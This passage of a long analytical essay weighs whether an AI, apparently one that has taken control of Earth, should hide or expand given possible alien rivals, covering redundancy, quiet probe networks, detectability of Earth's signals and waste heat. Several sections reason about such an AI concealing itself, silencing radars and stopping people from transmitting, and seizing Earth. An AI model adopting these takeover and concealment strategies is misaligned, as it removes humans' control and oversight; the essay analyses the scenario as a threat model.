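If the rival is less than 10 million light-years away, it arrives before the latecomer has left home. An AI therefore loses little by hiding when rivals are far away and a great deal when they are near. In the grabby aliens model, they are usually far away. In one typical scenario, with expansion at half the speed of light and n equal to 6, only 1% of grabby civilizations could meet another within 19 million years of starting, and a quarter could within about 490 million. Barnett also thought contact in the next thousand years very unlikely, since Earth would have to be almost exactly at the edge of somebody's territory. An AI that spent its first thousand years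 hiding and looking around would probably lose almost nothing.

Even without rivals, an AI that delays loses galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach. On Olson's figures, an expander that left today at half the speed of light could eventually get about 8.4 billion light-years from home. Leaving 20 million years later reduces that distance by about 10 million light-years and the reachable volume by 0.4%. At the galaxy density Kipping assumes, that is a loss of about 2.5 million galaxies out of 700 million. An AI with an unbounded goal could use those galaxies, unlike the archive AI, but it should still accept the loss if waiting improves its chances of survival by half a percent.

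An AI that hides until it sees a rival, and only then expands, gives up much of the space it could have claimed. If both expand at half the speed of light, the rival has already come halfway when its first light arrives, so the latecomer gets a quarter of the line between them instead of half. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it gets a twentieth. Olson found that above roughly three quarters of the speed of light, faster ships on both sides leave the latecomer with less, because the rival's head start outweighs the gain in range. Two visible rivals can leave it no open direction. If they are 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, a latecomer that travels at more than about 0.76 of the speed of light will run into one of their borders whichever way it goes. Greater distance helps little, because a more distant rival has had longer to grow by the time anyone sees it.

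### Ten systems instead of one

An agent with one home loses everything if an attacker destroys that home. If the archive AI keeps copies in ten systems, and each system independently has a 50% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore 99.9%, compared with 50% for a single system.

This calculation fails if one attack can destroy several systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that destroys all of them, and independent dangers make the total risk to each system still 50%. Ten systems then give about a 90% chance that at least one survives, and a thousand give about the same chance. If the whole 50% comes from attacks that destroy every system, ten systems have the same 50% chance of survival as one.

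An AI's colonies are likely to share dangers. A rival that finds one can search the neighbouring stars or trace the traffic between colonies. The colonies might also run the same software, so a single flaw could let an attacker into all of them. Hanson and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a civilization triggers vacuum decay, a change in the state of space itself that would spread at the speed of light and in effect destroy the universe.

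The AI could put its colonies far apart, give them different designs and limit contact between them, but it would then have less control over them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them*, Hanson argues that a civilization can enforce its rules within a single solar system but not across thousands of stars. The colonists' descendants might turn into something strange and come back to fight for the original home. Hanson expects some civilizations to forbid expansion for this reason. An AI might have less to fear, since it could copy its goals exactly and, by Omohundro's argument, each copy would want to keep them. But even perfect copies would come into conflict if each copy's goal was to protect itself.

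Expanding to more star systems gives the AI more energy for defence, and outposts to watch from. An outpost 100 light-years away that sees an attacker pass at half the speed of light can get a radio message home 100 years before the attacker arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, the attacker arrives only about a year after the message. Distance also limits the value of the extra strength, because help from a factory 100 light-years away takes at least a century to reach a battle at home.

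One commenter in *Dark Forest Theories* thought that an expander would soon be too strong for hunters to stop. It could spread to thousands of systems in a few thousand years, while hunters who never left home would have to wait for its light to reach them. Stopping every expander in time would require a hunter within about a thousand light-years of every habitable planet. The commenter allowed that an older hunter might win with faster ships and weapons that could blow up stars. But the hunter would have perhaps a thousandth of the expander's resources, and it would need to be older by enough to make up for that in every encounter, so the commenter expected an expander to win eventually somewhere in the galaxy.

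A participant in the 2012 LessWrong thread pointed out that extra resources may not make up for a late start unless technology has a ceiling. If progress never stops, the oldest civilization probably wins whatever the younger ones do. If it does stop, old and young civilizations end up with the same weapons, and the one with more stars has the advantage. Expansion therefore makes most sense for an AI that expects to reach the ceiling before it meets aliens.

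### How large a buffer

Bostrom's point about turning outside matter into defences applies even to an AI with a bounded goal. Such an AI needs no territory for its own sake, but a protective buffer has no obvious upper size. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. That AI could keep adding defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. If it wants to defend even one thing until the end of time, it has a reason to gather matter from all over the universe, in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now.

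Redundancy doesn't justify unlimited expansion. In the redundancy calculation, each new system halves the remaining risk, so the gains soon become tiny. Suppose each addition also brings a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that destroys everything. The nineteenth system is still worth adding because it cuts the risk by about two in a million, but the twentieth cuts it by slightly less than one in a million. If the dangers to each system are independent, the archive AI might therefore stop at about twenty systems.

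A settler is a different kind of danger, because it gets stronger by taking whatever the AI left outside its buffer. A buffer of a couple of dozen systems, or even a few thousand, would be no obstacle to a power with the 100,000 or more galaxies that Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilization to end up with. To hold off such a power by strength, even an AI that cares only about a single archive would have to expand on a similar scale until it met the other side's border.

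## The case for expanding without being seen

An agent can hold a star system without using much of its light. Astronomers on another planet might notice the infrared glow of a Dyson sphere, but they almost certainly wouldn't notice a small factory on an asteroid. An agent could therefore try to occupy thousands of systems while drawing so little power in each that none of them looks unusual. Writers disagree about why an agent would do this, and how long it has to stay hidden depends on the reason.

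### Waiting until nobody can flee

In the LessWrong post *Hidden universal expansion*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed that a civilization might hide only for a time. He had just co-written a paper suggesting that civilizations expand quickly and then sleep until the universe is colder, and he wanted a reason for them to conceal themselves. Permanent hiding seemed hard to justify. But if people on Earth saw an expanding civilization a hundred years before it arrived, they might rush to build advanced AI, collect the Sun's energy and launch escape ships at a large fraction of the speed of light. They couldn't stop the expansion, but the civilization might never catch their ships, and over billions of years of flight they could develop ways to damage it. To prevent this, the civilization could delay building Dyson swarms and other large works until it had surrounded anyone who might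 flee.

Armstrong thought this might delay construction by "many years or decades". That is long enough only for a very fast expander. Suppose every settled system waits T years before it builds anything large, and the ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light. The ships then reach a target before the light of the first construction only if the target's distance in light-years is less than

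T × v/(1 − v).

If a civilization waits 50 years after launching spacecraft before starting visible construction at home, light from that construction overtakes the spacecraft after 4,950 light-years at 99% of the speed of light, but after only 50 light-years at half the speed of light. To surprise a target 10,000 light-years away at half the speed of light, the civilization would have to delay construction at home for 10,000 years, and longer if it also wanted to get behind the target.

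A commenter objected that "fleeing" just means claiming more territory, which any civilization that wants territory should already be doing, so hiding wouldn't change what the target does. This is true of a target already expanding at full speed, but not of an AI that stays small and plans to expand once it sees a rival, because it would never see a rival that stays hidden. Armstrong's proposal therefore also gives an AI a reason not to hide first and expand later.

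Another commenter thought that surrounding anyone was needlessly complicated, since an attacker could shoot tiny self-copying machines at every planet at close to the speed of light. Armstrong replied that the next civilization might see the destruction, and that he wasn't convinced anyone could launch such fast probes both discreetly and with few resources. A third participant suggested that a hidden expander might surround a noisy civilization but let it keep broadcasting, because a sudden silence would alert other listeners. This would address Kent's doubt about stealthy conquest.

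### Rulers who leave the stars alone

Magnus Vinding, who has written about quiet expansion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers civilizations that may stay quiet indefinitely. They spread as widely as the grabby aliens in Hanson's model, but they make no obvious changes to the regions they occupy. They let life evolve there and step in only to stop a new civilization from becoming powerful enough to rival them. A planet like Earth could lie deep inside such a territory without its inhabitants knowing. Vinding claims only that people have neglected this possibility, not that it is true.

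He suggests several motives. An expander might fear unknown rivals, if only because it can't be sure of their intentions. It might want to learn from young civilizations. It might keep its settlements small so that they don't drift apart and fight each other. Or staying quiet might be an arrangement that suits everyone, much as states generally don't invade international waters, partly because a larger coalition would try to reverse the invasion. That comparison is imperfect because states can see each other's navies, while civilizations that hide from one another would struggle to show a would-be defector that any coalition exists.

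Vinding's positive argument is that quiet expanders let new civilizations arise, so a universe of them contains more observers at humanity's stage than a universe of loud, or "grabby", expanders. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers like us, which favours quiet expanders over loud ones. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. If the universe contains both kinds of expander, we would then probably be living in territory held by quiet ones. Vinding warns that such arguments are notoriously hard to assess and don't show that quiet expansion is likely in absolute terms.

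Hanson and colleagues could reply that quiet expanders don't explain why humans appeared so early. Vinding answers that humans may not be early, since nobody knows which stars can support life. Quiet expanders might also stop new life from arising once they meet hostile rivals, because they would then have less reason to hide.

If Vinding's rulers exist, an AI on Earth gains little by being invisible from afar, because the observers who matter may already be in the Solar System. They might leave it alone if it stayed small, but they would intervene if it expanded enough to become a potential rival.

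### Ten kilograms at a time

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the economist Sergey Ivliev argues that the turning point comes when AI systems can run, repair and extend industry beyond their home planet without supplies from it. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. After that, he argues, small probes become so cheap and useful that at least one civilization would send them.

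He imagines a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which humanity uses in a little over two seconds. Some ten thousand star systems lie within 100 light-years, and one launch a year would send a probe to each in ten thousand years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Counting only travel time, a wave of probes would cross the galaxy's disk in about 10 million years, less than 0.1% of the galaxy's age.

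Ivliev expects the nodes to be hard to see because they would be small, hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and copy themselves only a limited number of times. He still doubts that anyone has built such a network near us. If an old civilization had done so, he would expect some trace in the Solar System or among nearby stars. Nobody has found one, although few people have looked.

He disputes an argument that the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published in 2026. Popov expects civilizations to become too complex for their members to steer, and so to hand more of their decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading through the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would see no point in it, and the sky would be empty because advanced civilizations stay at home. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes a similar claim that the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio made in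 2024, that posthuman evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because natural selection won't drive it.

Ivliev accepts that an AI might reject flags and empires but argues that it could still want a backup. What is rational depends on the goal, and an AI that wants to preserve anything has a reason to keep copies elsewhere. I think his argument is stronger than Popov's, at least for small probes. Popov's conclusion follows only if prestige and romance are the main reasons to expand, and Omohundro argues that resources and self-protection are reasons too. Even if Popov were right, his conclusion would explain an empty sky only if nearly every AI made the same decision.

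Ivliev's own test for whether backups are worth sending is less convincing for an AI that fears aliens. It is that

p × V > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilization with only one home, V is the value of what it would lose, and c is the cost of the probes. Because c is tiny, almost any worry about disaster passes the test. But the formula leaves out the possibility that somebody finds a probe and traces it back. If r is the chance that this leads to the destruction of the home and all its copies, the probes also cost r × V, and with c close to zero the test becomes p > r. Cheap launches don't settle that comparison. It depends on how well the probes hide and on who is looking.

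### Whether quiet expanders can keep up

Ten million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy, but it is long enough for a faster expander to overtake a slower one. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) repeats an older estimate by the astronomer Michael Hart that travellers at a tenth of the speed of light could fill the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. If such an expander set out from the same region a million years after Ivliev's probes, it would overtake them about 11,000 light-years out.

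Jim Buhler raised the general form of this problem in a comment on Vinding's proposal. A quiet expander that uses resources on being careful has fewer left for speed, so faster and louder civilizations should end up with most of the territory. Another commenter said that an agent using only a fraction of each star's energy might travel more slowly. Vinding replied that building Dyson swarms also diverts resources from speed, and that an army claiming empty land would send light scouts before it built anything massive. Both kinds of expander might also reach the same physical limit on speed. Buhler accepted that the effect could be small if staying quiet takes few resources, or if hidden civilizations destroy the loud ones.

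The energy needed for launches supports Vinding, because a quiet expander doesn't need a Dyson sphere to travel fast if its probes are light. A 10-kilogram probe at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy. That is roughly 3,000 times as much as Ivliev's slow probe, but less than humanity uses in two hours. Even if the launcher wasted 99% of its energy, humanity's present power supply could launch one about every eight days.

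It is more likely to lose time at the stops. A factory that runs on little power takes longer to build the next probes. Suppose both sides fly at half the speed of light, but the loud one stops for 10 years at each system and the quiet one for 100. They start at the same time from homes a distance D apart, and neither takes systems from the other. In Olson's model, where speeds are equal, the border between them would be flat. If the loud side is k times faster, it curves all the way round the quiet side's home and forms a sphere with a radius of

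k × D/(k² − 1).

The loud side gets everything outside it. The table shows how the result depends on hop length and does not account for the expansion of the universe.

| Length of each hop (light-years) | Average speed of the loud side | Average speed of the quiet side | Radius of the quiet side's territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% of light speed | 8% of light speed | 0.27 D |
| 100 | 48% of light speed | 33% of light speed | 1.4 D |
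| 1,000 | 50% of light speed | 48% of light speed | 11 D |

An AI that expands quietly in short hops is soon surrounded by loud expanders. If it makes long hops instead, it nearly keeps pace, because 90 extra years matter little on a 2,000-year journey. It can later settle the systems it skipped. Its probes would have to survive the longer trips, and dust and braking become harder to handle at high speed, but loud expanders face these problems too.

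One participant in the discussion of *Hidden universal expansion* suggested hiding only the colonies far behind the frontier. Colonists at the frontier must move fast to compete for empty space, so they wouldn't bother to hide. Those far behind it have more to gain from hiding because their main concern is surviving an attack. But light from the frontier eventually reaches everybody, so others would know that somebody had settled the region where these colonists were hiding.

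### Keeping every outpost quiet

One defiant group could spoil a policy of staying hidden by building a Dyson swarm, expanding openly and drawing attention to its neighbours. Vinding replies that an advanced civilization might be very good at keeping itself stable, and that the reasons for staying quiet might convince any rational faction. If a small group did break away, a much larger one could chase it and keep it from accomplishing much.

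The last reply conflicts with Armstrong's argument, which assumes that runaways with a head start may never be caught. If he is right, a quiet empire can't count on catching its own rebels. A chase by a much larger force could itself be visible.

Staying hidden also requires extremely reliable nodes. If each node independently has a one-in-a-million chance of ever going loud, a network of a million nodes has only a 37% chance of staying quiet. In a network of a billion, about a thousand nodes would go loud. Ivliev wants the founders to be able to shut down any node, but an order to a node 10,000 light-years away takes 10,000 years to arrive. A node that started with humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year could be using the whole output of a star like the Sun after 44 years.

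An AI that copies itself exactly has an advantage here, since its copies wouldn't make independent choices. If it had sound reasons for silence, each copy would probably accept them. But the copies could also make the same mistake. If a million of them conclude from the same evidence that they should stop hiding, they will all reveal themselves.

The AI could instead build nodes that are physically unable to grow beyond a certain size. That would make defection much less dangerous, but it would also limit what the nodes could do in a war.

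### What a thin network can defend

A billion nodes, each using as much power as humanity does now, would together use one part in 20,000 of the Sun's output. A rival with a Dyson sphere that captured a tenth of its star's light would have 2,000 times as much power as the entire network.

A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* thought a light presence might be enough to defend a star system. In this view, a small probe can conquer an empty or primitive system but can't threaten one with nearly mature technology, and a system with a Dyson swarm and an advanced AI is safe from anything in the short run. Fortifying a system might then take only a few thousand tons of observatories and industry, enough to gather local materials faster than any probe that arrives later. The commenter would still build Dyson swarms around some stars to keep the frontier moving, and thought speed was a better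 strategy than stealth.

On this account, a quiet network is strong because it is there first. Its factories can start growing when a threat appears, so its defense depends on how much warning they get. A node that doubled its energy use every month instead of every year would match a star in less than four years instead of 44. A loud rival might give that much warning, but an expander that follows Armstrong's advice would try to give none. Nodes that were built without the ability to grow wouldn't benefit from a warning.

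Hunters have to find each node before they can strike it, so a large network is hard to wipe out, but it also gives them more chances to discover it. If a hunter has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ever noticing each node, it has a 63% chance of noticing at least one in a network of a million. A captured node might contain the locations of others, so the AI would do better to store as little information as possible in each node about the rest.

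A node that small leaves almost all of its star's output unused. For an AI with an unbounded goal, that energy is nearly everything it expanded to get, so it has a strong reason to treat staying quiet as temporary, as Armstrong did, and to start building once it feels safe. The archive AI loses much less by staying quiet. If about twenty copies are enough to guard against independent disasters, it can place them quietly and stop, though they wouldn't protect it from settlers.

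## Whether an AI that starts on Earth can still hide

Hiding works only for an agent that nobody has found yet, and an AI built on Earth would inherit whatever exposure the planet already has. Astronomers have argued for decades about how exposed humanity is, because some of them want to send messages to other stars and others want them to stop. Sending such messages is called METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, while SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, only listens.

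A distant observer could learn that Earth has life, that it has technology, or that it has a powerful AI. Evidence of life has been leaving Earth for billions of years, and evidence of technology for about a century. No AI has yet done anything large enough to see from another star.

### A living planet

Oxygen reacts readily with rock and other gases, so air holds a lot of it only if something keeps replacing it, as life does on Earth. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012) dates the rise of oxygen in Earth's air to about 2.4 billion years ago. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so light carrying this evidence of life reached every star in it more than two billion years ago. *Intentional astrobiological signaling and questions of causal impotence* (Chelsea Haramia, 2024) counts signs of habitability more broadly and estimates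 that Earth has shown them for 3.5 billion years or more.

Earth's light is hard to analyze from a distance because, as Haramia points out, gas and dust between the stars weaken it and the Sun is far brighter than Earth. But anyone interested has had two billion years to build a good enough telescope, and an AI can do nothing about light that has already left. If the AI removed the oxygen from the air tomorrow, an observer 1,000 light-years away would still see a living planet for 1,000 years, and would then see the oxygen disappear, which would itself look very odd.

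*A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (Kipping and Teachey, 2016) describes a way to hide a planet from observers who see it pass in front of its star. From some stars, Earth appears to cross the face of the Sun once a year, and this transit dims the Sun by less than one part in 10,000 for up to 13 hours. Astronomers have found most known planets by looking for such dips, and the starlight that passes through a planet's air during a transit also shows which gases are in it. Kipping and Teachey proposed firing a laser from Earth's night side towards the observer during each transit, varying its power to replace the light Earth blocks.

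The laser needs little power because it sends all its light in one direction, while the Sun shines in every direction. To hide the transit from a survey like NASA's Kepler mission, which measured brightness across a broad band of visible light, a 10-metre transmitter would need a peak of about 30 megawatts for some 10 hours a year. Hiding the transit at all wavelengths would take about 250 megawatts, spread over many lasers of different colours. Hiding it from one of the spectrometers on the James Webb telescope would take around 6,000 lasers. A lower-power option is to leave the transit visible and fill in only the colours that oxygen and ozone absorb, which would take about 160 kilowatts.

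Those figures are for a single target star. Earth can be seen crossing the Sun from only about one star in 215, or about 50 of the roughly ten thousand systems within 100 light-years. The power needed doesn't rise with distance, because the beam and the sunlight it has to match weaken at the same rate. Hiding transits at all wavelengths from those 50 would therefore take less than 20 megawatts, averaged over the year. Hiding them from every such star in the galaxy, very roughly half a billion, would take about 170 trillion watts, more than eight times the power humanity uses.

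Even then, the cloak would work only against observers at the 1 star in 215 from which Earth's transits are visible. Observers elsewhere could look for other signs, such as the slight wobble that Earth's gravity causes in the Sun, which a laser can't hide. Kipping and Teachey warn that an observer who measured the wobble but saw no transit might suspect a cloak. Hiding only the oxygen avoids this mismatch, but a telescope that photographed the planet directly would still detect the oxygen. They conclude that such lasers would probably be more useful for announcing a civilization than for hiding one. The cloak also can't hide earlier transits, because their light has already left, so an observer who had already recorded Earth's transits would see them stop.

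### A century of technology

Evidence of technology is much newer, and most of it is faint. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away humanity could detect its own technology with instruments that exist or are in development. They required each signal to be five times stronger than the noise. For radio signals, they assumed a telescope combining the Square Kilometre Array's mid-frequency dishes in South Africa with the MeerKAT dishes already there.

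| Sign of technology | Instrument and observing time | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | Square Kilometre Array and MeerKAT, 1 hour | 12,000 |
| NASA's transmissions to spacecraft (Deep Space Network) | Square Kilometre Array and MeerKAT, 1 hour | 65 |
| Laser signals to spacecraft | Keck II telescope in Hawaii, 10 hours | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air, at its 1980 peak | Planned 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 5.7 |
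| Mobile phone networks | Square Kilometre Array and MeerKAT, 1 hour | 4.0 |
| City lights | Planned 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 0.036 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, and even from there an observer with these instruments would miss city lights and narrowly miss phone signals. The observer could detect nitrogen dioxide, which comes partly from burning fuel, only at its peak level, and the air now contains a third to a half as much. Sheikh and colleagues expect that some industrial gases may fall below detectable levels within decades to centuries. An AI that wanted to hide could speed this up by burning less fuel.

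The signals with the two longest ranges haven't travelled that far yet. The first radio transmission was in 1895, so no human signal has gone farther than about 130 light-years. A sphere 100 light-years in radius contains only about one in ten million of the galaxy's stars.

Planetary radar bounces a narrow beam off asteroids and planets. The strongest was at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, until the telescope collapsed in 2020. By Haqq-Misra and colleagues' figures, its beam covered about a hundred-millionth of the sky at a time and was on for about 2% of the year. If it moved to a new patch every hour from the mid-1970s onwards, it covered about one ten-thousandth of the sky in all. Some 1,250 star systems lie within 50 light-years, so the chance that the beam has hit any of them is only about one in ten.

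The odds of detection rise as the beams travel farther. About a billion stars lie within 12,000 light-years, and on the same assumptions the beams will eventually cross about a hundred thousand of them. Each would get a short burst, and someone there would have to be listening when it arrived.

Military radar is harder to assess. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimated that a radio telescope with a square kilometre of collecting area could detect an American early-warning radar from 60,000 light-years away, assuming a very narrowband signal. Sheikh and colleagues treated military radars as broadband pulses and ranked them as less detectable than the Deep Space Network, which would limit detection to within 65 light-years. If the 60,000 light-year estimate is right, these radars may expose Earth more than Arecibo did, because their beams are thousands of times wider.

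All these ranges are for observers with telescopes like ours, but any aliens are probably much older than we are and may have larger ones. In Sheikh and colleagues' formula, the range of a radio signal grows with the square root of the receiver's collecting area. A receiver with 10,000 times the area would therefore detect mobile phones from 400 light-years away instead of 4, once the signals had travelled that far.

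### Whether silence still helps

Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, argued on the debate site Cato Unbound that silence no longer protects anyone. He reasoned that highly advanced civilizations would have equally advanced receivers, so any near us have known about us for decades. He concluded that a message could do no more harm than we have already done, and might do good if they are waiting for us to speak first. In 2017 his organization helped send a series of prime numbers and 36 pieces of music to Luyten's Star, 12.4 light-years away. The physicist James Benford (2017), in *Whispering At The Stars*, questioned the message's effectiveness and the hurry to send it.

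David Brin replied to Vakoch in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What's Out There!* (2014). He wrote that even very advanced aliens would need a huge, dedicated effort to pick up Earth's ordinary broadcasts. He also thought Vakoch's argument hypocritical, because people who send messages plainly hope to change something. He added that if older civilizations knew about Earth and wanted to talk, they could easily have sent a signal themselves.

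Brin mainly wanted a wide public discussion, including historians and biologists as well as astronomers, before anybody transmits. John Gertz, another critic, called for regulation in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016). According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), he would have governments prohibit targeted signals stronger than a television broadcast. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, Robin Hanson did a cost-benefit analysis of very loud radar signals and found that they aren't worth the risk if there is even a small probability that a hostile civilization hears them.

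Haramia examined the barn door argument, the kind of reasoning Vakoch used, which holds that it is too late to hide. In one version, a message adds too little to Earth's existing signals to matter. But a message aimed at a promising planet may be easier to notice than an equally strong radar beam aimed at an asteroid. In another version, aliens will detect Earth whether or not anyone sends a message. Nobody knows that, however, and a message could be the only signal that aliens ever detect. Haramia concludes that the effect of any one message is unknown, and that this uncertainty does not justify sending it.

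Haqq-Misra and colleagues weighed the benefits against the harms. In their model, the value of sending a message is

p × M + B − C,

where p is the chance that aliens detect it, M is the average good or harm of their response, B is the other benefits, such as public education, and C is the cost. A message weaker than Earth's radio leakage hardly changes p, so B and C decide whether to send it. A strong message raises p, and then everything depends on M, which might be positive or negative. They thought that weak messages should continue, and that radio was too valuable to give up. Lone Signal, a company with its own messaging project, paid for the study, and its transmissions fall into the weak category.

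In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) claimed to prove that only the discovery of aliens could tell us whether M is positive. The proof translates the question into the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no general method can solve. The proof fails because easy questions can be translated into the halting problem too. The conclusion may still be roughly right, since a ban on messages "until we know more" could easily last until contact.

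An AI in control of Earth could do more than ban messages to aliens. It could also turn off all the radars, something people have never given "the slightest thought" to, according to Seth Shostak, a SETI astronomer quoted in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* (Andrews, 2025). The AI could send its own traffic by cable and track asteroids with telescopes, though it would lose the precise orbits that radar gives. If Earth went quiet in 2050, observers 5,000 light-years away could detect human radio for only about 155 years. If they looked before or after that, they would see a living planet with no transmitters.

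The AI would also have to stop people from transmitting. That conflicts with Dhillon's suggestion that it hide behind an ordinary-looking human civilization, because a young species that suddenly stopped using radio would look unusual.

### What nobody has seen yet

A distant observer could not detect a powerful AI from anything that leaves Earth today, because the radio signals and gases would look the same whether people or machines produced them. Even if Vakoch is right and every neighbour has known about humanity for decades, no AI has yet taken over Earth or launched a fleet for them to see. The barn door argument is therefore weakest for the AI's own existence and expansion, which it would most want to conceal.

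Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) argues that aliens would most likely intervene because of the threat from a new spacefaring civilization, not for Earth's territory or resources. Such aliens might ignore a planet with oxygen and television but attack one that launches interstellar probes. An AI on Earth could still avoid provoking them by launching nothing and keeping its energy use low. It could do much less about aliens that attack at the first sign of technology, because some evidence of Earth's technology is already travelling through space.

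However, a careful hunter might not wait to see the AI. An alien who shared Naudé's view that intelligence leads to AI that spreads would treat a radio signal as an early warning of such an AI. Hiding the AI would then not help, although an AI that had stopped the radio signals early might still escape notice at more distant stars.

### Telling the aliens

A proposal posted on a forum in 2025 would have humanity deliberately reveal the AI's existence by broadcasting a warning that Earth may soon create an unfriendly superintelligence. The warning would add that nobody should run code or build machines from later Earth signals until they have checked who sent them. The worry is that such an AI could spread fastest by sending malicious instructions at the speed of light.

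The author hopes mainly to change the AI's calculations and doesn't expect aliens to come to the rescue. If other civilizations know to distrust the AI's signals, it gains less from seizing Earth and should accept less risk to do so. The message would also ask aliens to judge any AI by how it treated its makers, which might give the AI a selfish reason to spare humanity. Even if no alien ever heard the message, the AI might read about it in its training data and could not be sure that nobody was listening. A supporter compared this to shouting out of an open window that an intruder is about to kill you, when neither you nor the intruder knows whether the police are outside.

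Critics answered that the message would almost certainly reach no one, given the distances, the energy needed and the lack of a known target. They also thought it unnecessary, because aliens with probes nearby would already know what was happening on Earth. The author replied that distant or less advanced aliens might not know, and suggested aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. A warning would be more useful there because it would arrive longer before the AI did. The author admitted that most people would find the idea strange and that it could damage the credibility of people who work on AI safety. If humanity did build a trustworthy AI, aliens might also keep distrusting its signals.

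The energy objection is weaker than it sounds. By Sheikh and colleagues' figures, a receiver of about 1,400 square kilometres in Andromeda could detect a radar like Arecibo's, and by then the beam would be nearly 900 light-years wide and cover a great many stars. However, that receiver would pick up only a steady tone, and reading a text would take a far larger receiver.

A more serious problem is that the warning could push a cautious AI to expand. Such an AI hides to keep the chance of discovery low. A warning that others might hear raises that chance, and the AI can't take it back, so it would have less to gain by staying small. If the message had gone to Andromeda, the AI would have at least 2.5 million years to arm.

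## Whether waste heat can be hidden

Radio signals and light revealing the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere have already left, and an AI on Earth can't take them back, but it hasn't yet given off much heat of its own. If it could grow without giving off detectable heat, it could gain the strength that expansion offers while staying hidden. Whether it can is a question of physics, so it is easier to answer than most questions about aliens.

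### Why the energy comes back out

Energy doesn't disappear when a machine uses it. In a computer that runs on sunlight, the light drives a current that flips switches, and electrical resistance turns the energy into heat. Motors also produce heat through friction. A machine that runs steadily has to shed this heat as fast as it takes in power.

The machine can't turn all the heat back into useful power, because of the second law of thermodynamics. The law holds that total entropy, roughly a measure of how disordered energy is, never falls. An amount of heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q/T, so each joule carries more entropy at a lower temperature. An engine running on sunlight can therefore discard all the entropy that came in with the light in a small amount of low-temperature heat, which frees the rest of the energy for work. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson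 Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) derives a limit by which a shell around the Sun at Earth's distance could free about 93% of the light's energy. But that energy also becomes heat once the shell has used it for thinking or building, and the shell has to radiate all of it.

Dyson's 1960 proposal rested on the argument that any use of energy ends as heat, so it didn't matter to him why anyone had built the swarm. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) recounts that he expected the heat to show up at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, some twenty times that of visible light.

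### The temperature of a shell

In empty space, heat leaves as radiation. Each square metre of a dark surface at temperature T, measured in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), gives off σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. A complete shell of radius R has an outer area of 4πR². Its inner face radiates too, but that radiation only lands on the star or on another part of the shell. In a steady state the outer face must therefore give off the star's whole output L, so L = 4πR²σT⁴, and

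T = (L / 4πσR²)^(1/4).

A rigid shell would not stay centred on its star, so a real shell would have to be a swarm. The formula also works well for a dense swarm, and the table applies it to the Sun. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

| Radius of shell | Temperature | Wavelength where it glows most | Area compared with first shell | Most of the sunlight that can do work |
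|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 394 K | 7 micrometres | 1 | 93% |
| 10 AU | 125 K | 23 micrometres | 100 | 98% |
| 100 AU | 39 K | 74 micrometres | 10,000 | 99% |

All three shells give off the same 3.8 × 10^26 watts, but a larger shell emits it at longer wavelengths, which a given telescope may not detect. It also needs far more material. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 AU would take about as much mass as Earth. At 100 AU the same thickness would take 10,000 Earth masses, more than twenty times the mass of all the Sun's planets.

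That mass gains the builder little usable energy, since expanding the shell from 1 AU to 100 AU raises the share of sunlight that can do work only from 93% to 99%. Wright therefore expects Dyson spheres to be small and hot, because a builder short of material would do better to place it close to the star. An AI that made its shell colder to hide would use up a great deal of material it could have used elsewhere.

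The cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, also limits how cold a radiator can be. It fills all of space at 2.7 K, and starlight raises the practical minimum to around 4 K inside the galaxy. As a radiator approaches that minimum, the area it needs to shed a given amount of heat grows without limit.

### Computing in the cold

Colder machines have a real advantage when the work is computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information costs at least

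kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer sheds its heat. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in only one. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so at least that much entropy has to go somewhere else, and heat at temperature T has to carry it. The minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 300 K, about room temperature, and thirty times less at 10 K. Today's chips use at least a thousand times the minimum, so an AI could do far more computing without giving off any more heat just by building better hardware.

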